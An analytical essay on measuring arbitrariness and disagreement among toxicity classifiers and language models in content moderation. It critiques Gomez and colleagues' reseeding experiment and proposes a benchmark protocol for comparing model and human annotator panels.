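Arbitrariness depends on how many models we train. If two models conflict on a post, adding a third doesn't remove the conflict, so the figure can rise but never fall. For example, if each new model had a 2% chance of departing from the usual verdict on any given post, we would expect the figure to rise as we trained more models.

| Number of models | Expected arbitrariness | Expected pairwise disagreement |
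|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 35 | 51% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% |

The models are equally reliable in every row. Pairwise disagreement stays the same on average because it always compares two models drawn at random, though an estimate from a few models will be noisy. An arbitrariness figure is hard to interpret unless we know how many models were used to calculate it.

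For many real posts, the chance that a model will dissent is practically zero, so arbitrariness need not keep climbing towards 100% as models are added. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found that measured ambiguity levels off early, provided the models are varied enough.

Arbitrariness also treats a single dissenting model the same as an even split. Posts 3 and 4 contribute equally to it, and so would a post on which one model in 100 disagreed. Pairwise disagreement distinguishes these cases on a single post, but its average across posts may not. With five models, the mean is 24% if one model dissents on 60 of 100 posts, and also 24% if the models split three to two on 40 of them. Arbitrariness is 60% in the first case and 40% in the second, so it makes sense to report both measures. Frohnapfel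 and colleagues recommend also giving deployers information about conflicting predictions for individual people.

When toxic posts are rare, pairwise disagreement between two models can be low even if they never flag the same post. If each model flags 4% of posts, they can disagree on at most 8%. Raw agreement between annotators can be high for the same reason.

None of the measures detects mistakes that all the models share. If annotators unanimously judged post 2 harmless, all five models misclassified it, yet its self-consistency is perfect. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that their models consistently misclassified in this way. For items that annotators judge unanimously, we therefore also need to count how many models disagree with the annotators' label.

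Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that might let a developer estimate disagreement from accuracy, without retraining: under certain conditions, two independently trained models disagree about as often as one model is wrong. The main condition is that the models' combined scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies of the labels. Relying on this result for fine-tuned language models doesn't seem safe, because on reading questions, Zhou and colleagues' reseeded models disagreed only about a third as often as each was wrong.

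### Prompts and repeated runs

With a prompted language model there is no training seed to vary, but somebody still chose the wording of the prompt, and other wordings might have worked equally well. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, extend predictive multiplicity to this choice. They define prompt multiplicity for a model *G*, a set of questions and a set of prompt structures *p*₁ to *p*ᵣ. It exists if two of the prompts lead to different answers on at least one question *x*:

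*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*)) ≠ *G*(*p*ⱼ(*x*))

They measure disagreement between prompts as the share of questions on which at least two prompts give different answers. They call this share ambiguity, but it corresponds to arbitrariness as defined above because it has no reference prompt. They also use self-consistency, which here means the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer.

Researchers tested models on multiple-choice questions about facts. On a set of medical questions, they changed only the order of the answer options. The accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat, an open model from Meta, stayed close to 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, had almost the same accuracy, but its answers changed on only 31% of the questions.

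These percentages shouldn't be applied to moderation, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and got most of the medical questions wrong, which left plenty of room for their answers to change. The definition still applies if posts replace questions and verdicts replace answers. Ganesh and colleagues would treat a correct answer that depends on the prompt as cautiously as a wrong one, and a correct moderation verdict that depends on the prompt seems to deserve the same caution.

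The prompts being compared have to be equally good alternatives. Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to a prompt, which changes the policy. The resulting conflicts should not count as prompt multiplicity, because they come from applying a different rule rather than from arbitrary verdicts.

A language model can also give different verdicts on the same post when the prompt stays the same. Models usually generate text by drawing each word at random from a set of likely ones, so a different sampling seed can change the verdict. If a model flags a post in 90% of runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time.

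A model's inconsistency between runs can look like disagreement between models. Suppose model A flags a post in 90% of runs and model B flags it in 80%. Their usual verdicts agree, but if we run each model once, they will conflict with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. To find out whether two models differ, we have to run each of them several times on every post and compare their usual verdicts. Operators can often reduce the problem by making the model always choose the most likely word, but this only fixes one of its possible answers, and a borderline verdict is still borderline.

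### Changes after an update

Verdicts can also change when a developer replaces one version of a model with the next. The name for this is predictive churn. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, use the standard definition, the share of items on which the old model *A* and the new model *B* differ:

churn = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*h*_A(*x*) ≠ *h*_B(*x*)]

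For two models, churn is calculated the same way as pairwise disagreement, but it compares an old model with a new one that is supposed to be better, so some verdicts should change. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn must be at least 1%, which happens when the new model corrects some old mistakes and makes no new ones. It can be as high as 19% if the new model corrects all the old mistakes (10% of items) and gets a different 9% wrong. When a joke that the old model accepted is now removed, the new model may have corrected a mistake or made a new one.

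*Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* concludes that multiplicity (conflicts between competing models' predictions) and churn (changes in predictions after a model is updated) are distinct, though researchers sometimes conflate them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured how much the two overlap by training standard neural networks on three datasets about income, credit and mortgages. They tested two kinds of update, one that doubled the training data and one that added the last 5%. The competing models had already conflicted on 73% to 85% of the items whose predictions changed after the small update, and on 47% to 68% of those that changed after the large one. Retraining a model with new seeds before release can therefore identify many of the verdicts that a minor update is likely to change, but it will miss many of those that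 change when much of the training data is new.

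## The experiment that compared reseeded classifiers with human annotators

In an experiment published in 2024, Gomez and colleagues tested whether competing models disagree about the same posts that people do. It seems to have been the first direct test of this in content moderation. They used versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by 2026 standards, so their percentages describe an older generation of moderation tools. They left out GPT-4, which some people were already using for moderation, because they had no access to its weights and couldn't produce equally good versions of it.

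### Training the competing models

The researchers tested eight toxicity classifiers, each with more than 3,000 downloads, from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They chose the two best performers as reference models, then fine-tuned each many times, changing only the random seed.

The first group of models started from ToxDectRoBERTa, a RoBERTa model that other researchers had already adapted to toxic language, and was trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about social groups. Many of these statements are hostile but contain no slur or swearword. The second group started from ordinary RoBERTa and was trained on the Jigsaw data, a collection of online comments from two public competitions. There were fewer Jigsaw runs because each took more than three hours.

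| | ToxiGen models | Jigsaw models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in each model | 355 million | 124 million |
| Training examples | 4,601 | 100,000 |
| Seeds tried | 40 | 20 |
| Margin *ε* | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Models kept | 35 | 16 |

The researchers had already searched for good training settings (60 complete runs for ToxiGen) and kept those settings fixed. They then used the confidence-interval method to discard models that were worse than the reference.

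The published version gives the number of Jigsaw models kept as 18, but the preprint's figure of 16 is more likely to be right. In both versions, a looser margin kept 17 models, and loosening the margin can't reduce the number kept.

This rule removes models that are worse than the reference but not models that are better. The ToxiGen reference classified 96.0% of its training sentences correctly, while the 40 reseeded models averaged 98.2%. On ToxiGen's test sentences, the reseeded models' accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 86.8%. These accuracies are close enough that a developer might have ended up with any of the models, but a few were probably slightly better than the rest.

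### How often the models conflicted

Gomez and colleagues measured disagreement on the test portions of four datasets: ToxiGen; DynaHate, whose sentences were meant to fool classifiers; Social Bias Frames, which contains mostly implicit toxicity; and HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset.

| Test set | ToxiGen models: arbitrariness | ToxiGen models: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw models: arbitrariness | Jigsaw models: pairwise disagreement |
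|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.7% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.0% | 29.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.4% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

These figures contain small errors that don't affect the general result. The preprint gives 8.3% instead of 8.4% for the ToxiGen models' overall pairwise disagreement, and a few of its other figures differ by up to three percentage points. The appendix also reports that arbitrariness was 34.0% with 38 ToxiGen models, slightly lower than with 35, although adding models can never lower it.

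The ToxiGen models look much less consistent than the Jigsaw models by arbitrariness, but part of that gap exists because there were 35 ToxiGen models and 16 Jigsaw models. The gap in pairwise disagreement is only 1.5 points. Arbitrariness was also still rising with the number of models when the training runs stopped. Including all 20 Jigsaw models raised it from 29.6% to 31.6% on HateXplain, though the four extra models were also less accurate.

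We shouldn't read 34% as an estimate for ordinary posts. The researchers picked these datasets partly because they are hard for classifiers, and 42% to 59% of the sentences in each are toxic, far more than on a typical platform.

### How lopsided the conflicts were

Gomez and colleagues also state that, where the ToxiGen models conflict, they split on average about 14% to 86%. We can derive this from the two overall figures. If a share *q* of the models gives the minority verdict on a sentence, two randomly chosen models disagree about it with a probability of roughly 2*q*(1 − *q*). Sentences on which all models agree add nothing to the average. The whole 8.3% therefore comes from the 34.2% of sentences with a conflict, and the average pairwise disagreement on those sentences is

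0.083 / 0.342 = 0.243

Solving 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 0.243 for the minority share *q* gives 0.14, or about five of the 35 models against the other 30. The same calculation for the Jigsaw models gives a split of about 17% to 83%, or roughly three models against 13.

The derivation assumes that the models split in the same proportion on every sentence where they disagree, which is unlikely. If instead a single model disagreed with the rest on 59% of those sentences and the models split 17 to 18 on the other 41%, arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement would be almost unchanged. But the verdict on 14% of all sentences would be close to a coin toss, whereas with a uniform 14–86 split none would be.

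The researchers compare their models to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases. If the typical split really is 14 to 86, that coin is heavily weighted, and most seeds would give the same verdict. The paper doesn't report how many models flagged each sentence, so we can't tell how many sentences split the models about evenly.

### Errors that the models shared

Both reference models were accurate on data like their own training data but did poorly elsewhere.

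| Test set | ToxiGen reference | Jigsaw reference | Always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 66.9% | about 58% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 56.9% | about 56% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 62.4% | about 53% |
| HateXplain | 67.8% | 65.9% | about 59% |

The last column follows from the share of toxic sentences in each full dataset. On DynaHate, a program that labeled every sentence harmless would have done almost as well as either classifier.

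The reseeded models agreed with each other much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If each Jigsaw model was wrong on 43% of DynaHate sentences, as its reference was, two models with independent errors would disagree on about 49% of sentences. They actually disagreed on 6%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a 43% error rate would then mean that both models were wrong on about 40% of sentences and exactly one was wrong on another 6%.

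Some of these are errors only by DynaHate's definition. Its label covers abuse aimed at characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin, while the Jigsaw label covers any comment rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. When a model trained on Jigsaw flags an ordinary insult, it applies the Jigsaw label correctly, but the result counts as an error on DynaHate.

The low accuracy also weakens the claim that the models were equally good, which the researchers checked on the data they had used for training. Two ToxiGen models that do equally well on ToxiGen may not do equally well on DynaHate, so some of the conflicts on DynaHate may be between a better model and a worse one. A developer who tested the models on DynaHate would then have a reason to prefer one.

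### Clear and disputed sentences

To compare the classifiers with people, the researchers needed datasets that kept each annotator's label separate. They added Measuring Hate Speech, which contains social media comments, and WikiDetox, which contains Wikipedia discussion comments that Wulczyn and colleagues collected. They also used ToxiGen and HateXplain, which have three annotators per sentence.

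Both groups of models tended to disagree more on disputed sentences than on clear ones, but Gomez and colleagues still describe the level of disagreement on clear sentences as high. They present the rates only in bar charts and give no percentages for clear sentences in the text.

For WikiDetox, the appendix gives rates across clear and disputed comments together. Arbitrariness was 26.5% for all 40 ToxiGen models and 4.7% for all 20 Jigsaw models, and pairwise disagreement was 6.3% and 1.3%, respectively. The rates for clear comments alone were presumably lower, since the models disagreed more on the disputed ones.

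The models disagreed more on disputed sentences even though they were trained on merged labels, not the annotators' individual votes. The extra disagreement must have come from the wording of those sentences, or from similar sentences with conflicting labels.

The models' disagreement on clear sentences is evidence that they don't simply reproduce human disagreement, but I think it is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because most of these tests used a classifier on a task it hadn't been trained for. ToxiGen's annotators rated whether a statement about a social group would be harmful to anyone. WikiDetox's annotators looked for personal attacks and toxic comments in arguments between Wikipedia editors. Ten people might all recognise a comment as an attack on an editor, while models trained on statements about social groups have learned little that helps them classify it and split more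 or less by chance. This is a real problem if a platform uses the classifier that way, but we may not be able to infer much from it about a model that has learned the platform's own rules.

The fairest test in the experiment is probably the one that ran the ToxiGen models on ToxiGen's own test sentences. The task was the same as in training and the sentences were new, yet the models still disagreed on 28.6% of them overall. But each sentence had only three annotators, so some of the unanimous labels will have been due to chance.

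Gomez and colleagues go further and write that models struggle with statements that would be obvious to any human judge. Their example is "Hello world", but they don't report that any models disagreed about it. They don't print any clear sentence on which the models conflicted, so readers can't judge how obvious these sentences were.

### Which comments counted as clear

Gomez and colleagues counted a comment as disputed if its annotators didn't all give it the same label, so a comment with only one annotator always counted as clear. Comments in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset have between one and 815 annotators, and the researchers don't mention removing those with only one.

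Many of the comments counted as clear may have had only one annotator. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used 2,974 comments from the same dataset, of which 2,235 had at least two human annotations. The other quarter had one annotator each. If the whole dataset is similar, nearly 10,000 of its comments would have counted as clear on the basis of a single person's label. A second annotator would have disagreed with some of those labels, so counting these comments as clear would raise the models' apparent disagreement on clear comments.

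The opposite problem affects comments with very many annotators. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), the dataset includes 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations, that its creators used to build their measurement scale. If each annotator had a 1% chance of dissenting, 200 annotators would all agree only 13% of the time. Few comments have that many annotations, though. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 135,556 annotations for 39,565 comments, an average of 3.4, and the reference comments raise that average. The researchers did not correct for these differences in the number of annotators.

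It is also unclear what counted as a vote. Gomez and colleagues write that they treated a comment as toxic if the dataset's hate speech score, which they describe as running from 0 to 1, was above 0.5, and then took a majority vote of the annotators. But one of the dataset's creators explains in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *hatespeech 3-class column*, that the score already combines the answers of everyone who rated the comment. The creator's example of a friendly comment scores −4.28, which is outside the range the paper describes. A combined score can't show whether the annotators agreed. The dataset also contains their separate answers, so the comparison was possible, but the paper doesn't explain which answers were used.

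The votes in the other datasets are easier to follow, but the researchers had to reduce more detailed answers to yes or no. ToxiGen's annotators rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only ratings above 3 counted as toxic. Ratings of 1 ("not at all" harmful) and 3 (ambiguous) therefore counted as agreement, while ratings of 3 and 4 made a sentence disputed. In HateXplain, "hateful" and "offensive" both became "toxic", so a sentence could count as clear even if its three annotators disagreed about which of the two applied. The researchers acknowledge that models predicting degrees of toxicity might show a different amount of arbitrariness.

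WikiDetox's clear comments are the most trustworthy because between eight and 46 annotators judged each one. But even when eight annotators all agree, a sizeable minority of a larger group might disagree.

### Familiar data and the low Jigsaw figures

On WikiDetox, the Jigsaw models disagreed far less than the ToxiGen models did. Gomez and colleagues attribute this to WikiDetox being part of the Jigsaw training data. A classifier should be more consistent on comments whose labels it has seen, so WikiDetox wasn't a proper test for the Jigsaw models.

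However, memorised comments can't fully explain the models' consistency. The researchers drew their 100,000 training comments at random from about 2.2 million, so the models should have seen fewer than one in twenty of the WikiDetox comments. More likely, the Jigsaw models were consistent because they had learned from the same kind of comments, labelled using similar questions. Only about 8% of WikiDetox comments are toxic, which also helps because many harmless comments are easy to classify.

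If that is right, a platform that trains a classifier on its own posts might see a conflict rate closer to the Jigsaw models' 4.7% than to 34%. When only 8% of comments are toxic, even that lower rate could still affect a large share of the comments that a model removes.

### Differences between targeted groups

The sentences in the four main test sets are labeled by the group they target, so the researchers could compare arbitrariness across those groups. Both the ToxiGen and Jigsaw models showed more arbitrariness on anti-LGBTQ sentences than on misogynistic or misandrist ones. For the ToxiGen models, the rates were 35% on anti-LGBTQ sentences and about 30% on misogynistic or misandrist ones. The gap was wider for the Jigsaw models, which also showed more than twice as much arbitrariness on racist sentences as on misogynistic or misandrist ones.

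An earlier section of the paper gives different rates, 38% for sentences about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones. The two passages compare different pairs of groups, but both include misogynistic and misandrist sentences, for which the later passage gives a rate of about 30%. The earlier section doesn't name its models, so the 20% may come from the Jigsaw models. Even so, 38% is slightly less than twice 20%, which doesn't quite fit the later statement that the Jigsaw models' rate for racist sentences was more than twice as high. The direction is the same in both passages, but I wouldn't rely on the exact size of any of these gaps.

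The cause of the gaps is also unclear. Gomez and colleagues pooled the four datasets before comparing groups, but the ToxiGen models' arbitrariness varied from 28.6% to 35.7% between datasets. If more of the anti-LGBTQ sentences came from a harder dataset, that alone could produce a five-point gap. Comparing groups within each dataset would be more informative. The researchers note that ToxiGen, which has about the same number of sentences for every group, may spread arbitrary verdicts more evenly across groups.

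The researchers treat unequal rates as discrimination under human-rights principles. But the labels record whom a sentence targets, not who wrote it. If models disagree about a sentence labeled as targeting LGBTQ people, it could mean that some leave abuse online, or that some remove a harmless post about LGBTQ people, possibly written by an LGBTQ person. The arbitrariness measure counts both cases the same way, so it doesn't show which happened more often.

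## How to compare a panel of models with a panel of people

Gomez and colleagues compared groups of 35 and 16 models with panels that often had only three annotators. Even if the models were as reliable as the people, they would have been unanimous much less often because their groups were larger. If each judge departs from the usual verdict on a random 5% of posts, three judges are unanimous on 86% of posts (0.95³ + 0.05³), but 35 are unanimous on only 17%. Any two of these judges disagree on 9.5% of posts (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), regardless of panel size.

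### Shrinking the larger panel

The simplest remedy is to work out how often a smaller group of models would have split. This takes no retraining. If *m* of *M* models flag a post and we draw *k* of the *M* at random, then

chance of a split = 1 − [C(*m*, *k*) + C(*M* − *m*, *k*)] / C(*M*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The expression in square brackets is the number of unanimous draws, in which all flag the post or all keep it.

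Suppose 5 of 35 models flag a post. There are 6,545 ways to choose three of the 35. All three flag the post in 10 of these panels, and none do in 4,060. The other 2,475 panels are split, so a randomly chosen panel has a 38% chance of disagreeing. Arbitrariness counts this post as a full conflict, although a panel of three would usually miss the disagreement. Averaging the chance of a split over all posts gives the rate at which three models would disagree. Unlike the calculation with 5% dissent, this one starts from the models' actual votes, so it doesn't assume that they err independently.

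The size of a human panel also affects how often it is unanimous. If one of ten annotators dissents, the post counts as disputed, but three annotators drawn at random from the ten would all agree 70% of the time, and the post would then count as clear.

When three judges answer a yes-or-no question about each post, the share of posts on which they split is 1.5 times their average pairwise disagreement. This is because any split is two to one, so two of the three pairs disagree, and no pair disagrees when the judges are unanimous. ToxiGen has three annotators per sentence, so three is the right panel size for its test sentences.

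| Models | Some conflict in the whole group | Three random models split |
|---|---|---|
| 35 ToxiGen models | 28.6% | 10.2% |
| 16 Jigsaw models | 15.4% | 6.5% |

Well over half of the apparent disagreement disappears. HateXplain also has three annotators per sentence. On its test set, the ToxiGen models show more arbitrariness than the Jigsaw models, but three models drawn from either group would split on about 12% to 13% of sentences. These rates cover all the sentences in each test set, whether clear or disputed.

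The shortcut doesn't work for larger panels, because four judges can split three to one or two to two, and these splits involve different numbers of conflicting pairs. For WikiDetox, where the number of annotators ranges from eight to 46, a fair comparison requires the number of models that flagged each comment.

### Human agreement on clear posts is partly a result of selection

Even with equal panels, the comparison has another bias. Researchers classify posts as clear because the annotators agreed about them, so disagreement among those annotators is zero by construction. Researchers didn't select the posts for agreement among the models, so any conflict between models will look like a failure that people don't share.

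The human disagreement rate has to come from annotators who had no part in selecting the posts, because those who did agree on every one by definition. In an earlier example, 800 posts had a dissent rate of 2% and 200 had a dissent rate of 30%. Three annotators would agree on about 827 of these 1,000 posts. A fourth annotator would disagree with their label on nearly 5% of the 827, and two new annotators would disagree with each other on about 7%. Two models that disagreed on 7% of those posts would be as consistent with each other as two people.

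*HateCheck* (2020), a set of test statements for hate-speech classifiers, offers a precedent for checking labels with people who did not choose them. Each of its 3,901 statements was written with an intended label, then judged by five trained annotators. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the statements. The researchers removed the other 22 and every statement built from the same templates, for a total of 173. A benchmark of real posts would probably lose far more at this stage, since nobody wrote those posts to be unambiguous.

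### What a new seed corresponds to in people

Two reseeded classifiers differ only by chance, while two annotators have led different lives and may read the rules differently. Comparing language models from two companies is therefore closer to asking two people than reseeding is, since reseeding is more like asking one person the same question again after they have forgotten their first answer.

The analogy is loose, because a new seed reruns a model's training, and a person can't be retrained from the same starting point. But it suggests which human figure to compare with each model figure, and the two human figures can differ.

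In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to label 50 items for each of four language tasks, then to label the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds. On offensive language, people repeated their own answer 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. Across all four tasks, the most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their answers. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed strongly, so people would presumably be more consistent on clear posts.

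We can use these two percentages to estimate roughly how much of the disagreement is a difference of opinion. Suppose everyone departs from their own usual answer at the same rate on every item. Two people with the same usual answers would then disagree 25.6% of the time, as often as people contradicted themselves. To reach the observed 31.7%, their usual answers would have to differ on about one item in eight. The rate surely varies between items, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference of opinion on hard items comes from people being unsure.

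By contrast, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separated the sources of disagreement in one labelling project and found mostly stable differences. Some annotators kept to their own reading, and some pairs consistently agreed or diverged. The share of disagreement that is stable probably depends on the task. This share affects the comparison with models because two people who consistently differ can often explain why, and a policy team can then settle the question, whereas models that differ only in their random seed disagree by chance.

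The natural baseline for reseeded classifiers is how often one annotator repeats their own verdict, and for different systems it is how often different annotators agree. Gomez and colleagues instead compared reseeded classifiers with different annotators. This favored the models, because reseeded classifiers have fewer sources of disagreement than people with different opinions, though the unequal panel sizes worked against the models.

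The first baseline is rarely available. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

Different models may also be less independent of one another than different people are. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) cites findings that language models' errors are strongly correlated, and more so among the more accurate models. Five models from five companies may therefore provide fewer than five independent judgments.

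### Four combinations of agreement

Once the panels are comparable, each post falls into one of four groups.

| | Models agree | Models split |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | All the models give the consensus label, or all give the opposite label | The models are uncertain where people are not |
| People split | The models all take the same side of a human dispute | The post divides both people and models |

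If people agree and the models split, the verdict depends on which model the platform uses. Gomez and colleagues drew attention to this case. In the opposite case, where people split and the models agree, moderation will look orderly, but the models will give the same verdict on a contested question every time, and the people on the losing side will never get a different result by chance.

The top-left cell includes both posts where every model matches the annotators' label and posts where every model contradicts it, and no measure of disagreement can tell the two apart. Cooper and colleagues consider it partly an advantage that self-consistency doesn't use labels, since recorded labels can be biased. When every model gets a clear post "wrong", the mistake may be the models' or the annotators', and somebody has to read the post to find out which.

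A post's position in the table shows who disagrees about it, but explaining the disagreement takes separate evidence. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to assign causes to the cells of a similar table for people, which crossed agreement between annotators with each annotator's agreement with themselves. They expected ambiguous items to score low on both. They expected subjective items to score low on the first and high on the second, because each annotator would hold consistently to their own view. Two researchers then marked each item as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, but their marks had no significant relationship to the agreement scores. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on offensive language.

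### How disagreement relates to error

We need the labels again to separate the two outcomes in the top-left cell. When verdicts are yes or no, as in the earlier ten-post example, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

For any pair of models, each post has zero, one or two errors. A post with one error adds half an error to the pair's average, and a post with two adds a whole one. This gives

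mean error = joint error + ½ × pairwise disagreement

where joint error is the share of posts that both models get wrong. Rearranged, it becomes

pairwise disagreement = 2 × (mean error − joint error)

Kim gives this identity and notes that it still holds when averaged over every pair in a group. Kim applied it to multiple-choice questions. Two models can both get such a question wrong with different answers, so "disagreement" there means that exactly one model was right. In yes-or-no moderation, exactly one model is right whenever two models give different answers.

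We can apply the identity to the ToxiGen models on ToxiGen's own test sentences. Their mean accuracy was 85.0%, which is a mean error of 15.0%, and their pairwise disagreement was 6.8%, so their joint error was 15.0 − 3.4 = 11.6%. A model trained with another seed would therefore also make about 77% of one model's errors. (The accuracy figure averages all 40 models, while the disagreement figure covers the 35 that the researchers kept. Using the 6.9% disagreement among all 40 also gives 77%.) If the models had erred independently, both would have been wrong on only about 2% of sentences, and they would have disagreed on 25.5%.

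By the same figures, a team that trained three models and reviewed only their conflicts would miss about as many sentences with errors as it found. Three of these models, drawn at random, split on 10.2% of sentences. All three are wrong on a further 11.6% if exactly one is wrong in every split, or on a further 8.2% if two are. In some of these errors, the model disagreed with a two-to-one majority of annotators, so not all of them are plain mistakes.

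Image classifiers come closer to the earlier rule that well-calibrated models disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved that the rule holds on average and found that it roughly held for networks retrained on the same pictures with new seeds. In moderation, calibration would mean that among posts flagged by 30% of the reseeded models, 30% are toxic. The label would then behave like the verdict of one more model, so a model would disagree with the label as often as with another model.

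The ToxiGen models disagreed with each other less than half as often as they were wrong, so they agreed too often to be calibrated in this sense. An operator who saw 34 of 35 such models agree would be inclined to trust the verdict more than they should.

Low disagreement between models on a new set of posts also does not show that their error is low. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and that checking calibration on new data requires the labels that estimating error from disagreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

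The identity holds for both models and people on any set of posts, including clear ones, with the consensus label as the reference. The table below uses the 827 clear posts from the earlier example and adds two invented models.

| | Two new annotators | Two invented models |
|---|---|---|
| Average departure from the consensus label | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Disagreement with each other | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| Both depart from the consensus label | 1.1% | 7.5% |

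The models depart from the consensus label twice as often as people do, but they mostly do so on the same items. A comparison based only on disagreement within each panel would therefore make the models look more consistent than people.

### A benchmark protocol

A benchmark that avoided these problems could proceed as follows.

1. Have at least ten people label each post independently, and keep a record of who gave which label. Even ten unanimous votes allow a dissent rate of up to 26%. Comparing whole systems reliably may take more. When researchers took account of each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). It is also worth counting the labels that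 actually arrived. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that a few comments in the data from Kumar and colleagues' survey, which was meant to have five raters each, have vastly more, very likely through an error.

2. Give the posts that come out as clear to at least three new annotators. Their departures from the consensus label, and their disagreement with each other, are the human baseline. If the models differ only in their seeds, also ask some of the original annotators again. A gap of at least two weeks seems sensible, because two earlier experiments that Abercrombie and colleagues review found that people contradict themselves more as the interval grows. A repeat within the same session mostly tests memory.

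3. Compare panels of equal size. With three new annotators, use the rate at which three models would split, calculated from the number of models that flagged each post. The models should get the same question as the annotators and the same amount of surrounding conversation.

4. Match the share of posts that each model flags. Two models have to conflict on at least the difference between their flag rates, even if they rank every post in the same order. Suppose one model flags 22% of posts and another flags 8%, with 6% flagged by both. They conflict on 18% of posts, and 14 points of that come from the first model being stricter. The other 4 points come from posts that only the more lenient model flagged, and an equal number in the other direction, which strictness can't explain. Where models return scores, the researchers can set thresholds on a separate sample so that flag rates match. Where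 models return only a verdict, the researchers can report the two components. Results at the settings a platform really uses should appear as well, since those settings determine what happens to users.

5. Use posts that none of the models trained on. For language models trained on much of the public web, this probably means newly collected posts, because the older datasets have been online for years. Refusals to answer need a category of their own. Kim kept only the questions that every model had answered validly, which cut one test from 500 questions to 400, and warns that the gaps were not random. In moderation, refusals might well cluster on the most hateful posts, and dropping those would remove some of the clearest toxic items in the benchmark.

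6. Report shared and idiosyncratic error separately. Joint error and half the pairwise disagreement add up to the mean error, so readers can check the figures against each other. Unanimously toxic and unanimously harmless posts need separate figures too. Someone should then read every post on which all the models oppose the annotators.

7. Calculate confidence intervals that allow for the choice of posts and the choice of judges. The intervals in Gomez and colleagues' results, such as 28.6% plus or minus 3.2 points, reflect which sentences were in the test set but not which seeds the researchers happened to draw. Kim's intervals reflect which models were in the group but not which questions. To cover both, researchers can repeatedly draw posts and judges at random from those they have, with replacement, and recalculate the result each time, ignoring any pair that consists of one judge drawn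 twice. Counting pairs as separate evidence would make the intervals too narrow, because 35 models form 595 pairs but are still only 35 models. The number of posts matters as well. To pin down a split rate of about 5% to within one point takes roughly 1,800 clear posts, even before allowing for the choice of judges. If the rate for toxic posts is to be equally precise, about 1,800 of the posts must be unanimously toxic, and a random sample from an ordinary platform would have to be enormous to contain that many.

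## What happens across different moderation systems and language models

A platform choosing a moderation model usually compares products from different companies. These products differ in much more than their random seed, so we should expect them to disagree more often than classifiers that differ only in seed.

Most research on this question doesn't check whether people agree about the posts, so it gives only indirect evidence about content that annotators judge unanimously. Two experiments come closer. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on 1,000 posts that both annotators had called safe. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used 365 posts that annotators in five countries had labeled as hate speech.

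### Nine classifiers and three million comments

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) is an early and very large comparison of nine classifiers on the same three million YouTube comments. The paper calls this a noise audit, which means giving the same cases to several decision-makers and measuring how much their verdicts vary. It doesn't require correct answers, so the researchers could use far more comments than people could feasibly label.

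Eight of the nine classifiers were BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset of offensive language. The ninth was Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier. The comments came from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, a million from each.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.27 for the CNN comments, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. Nearly half of the comments got no flags, and only 0.03% got flags from all nine classifiers. About 17.5% got a flag from exactly one classifier, so a platform using any of the other eight would have left the comment up. Another 10.1% split the classifiers five to four.

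We can estimate pairwise disagreement from these shares. When one of nine classifiers flags a comment, 8 of the 36 pairs conflict, and when four or five flag it, 20 of the 36 do. Two classifiers drawn at random conflicted on between 14% and 23% of all comments, depending on how the remaining quarter or so split. The reseeded classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained conflicted on 7% to 8%, even though their test sentences were chosen to be hard.

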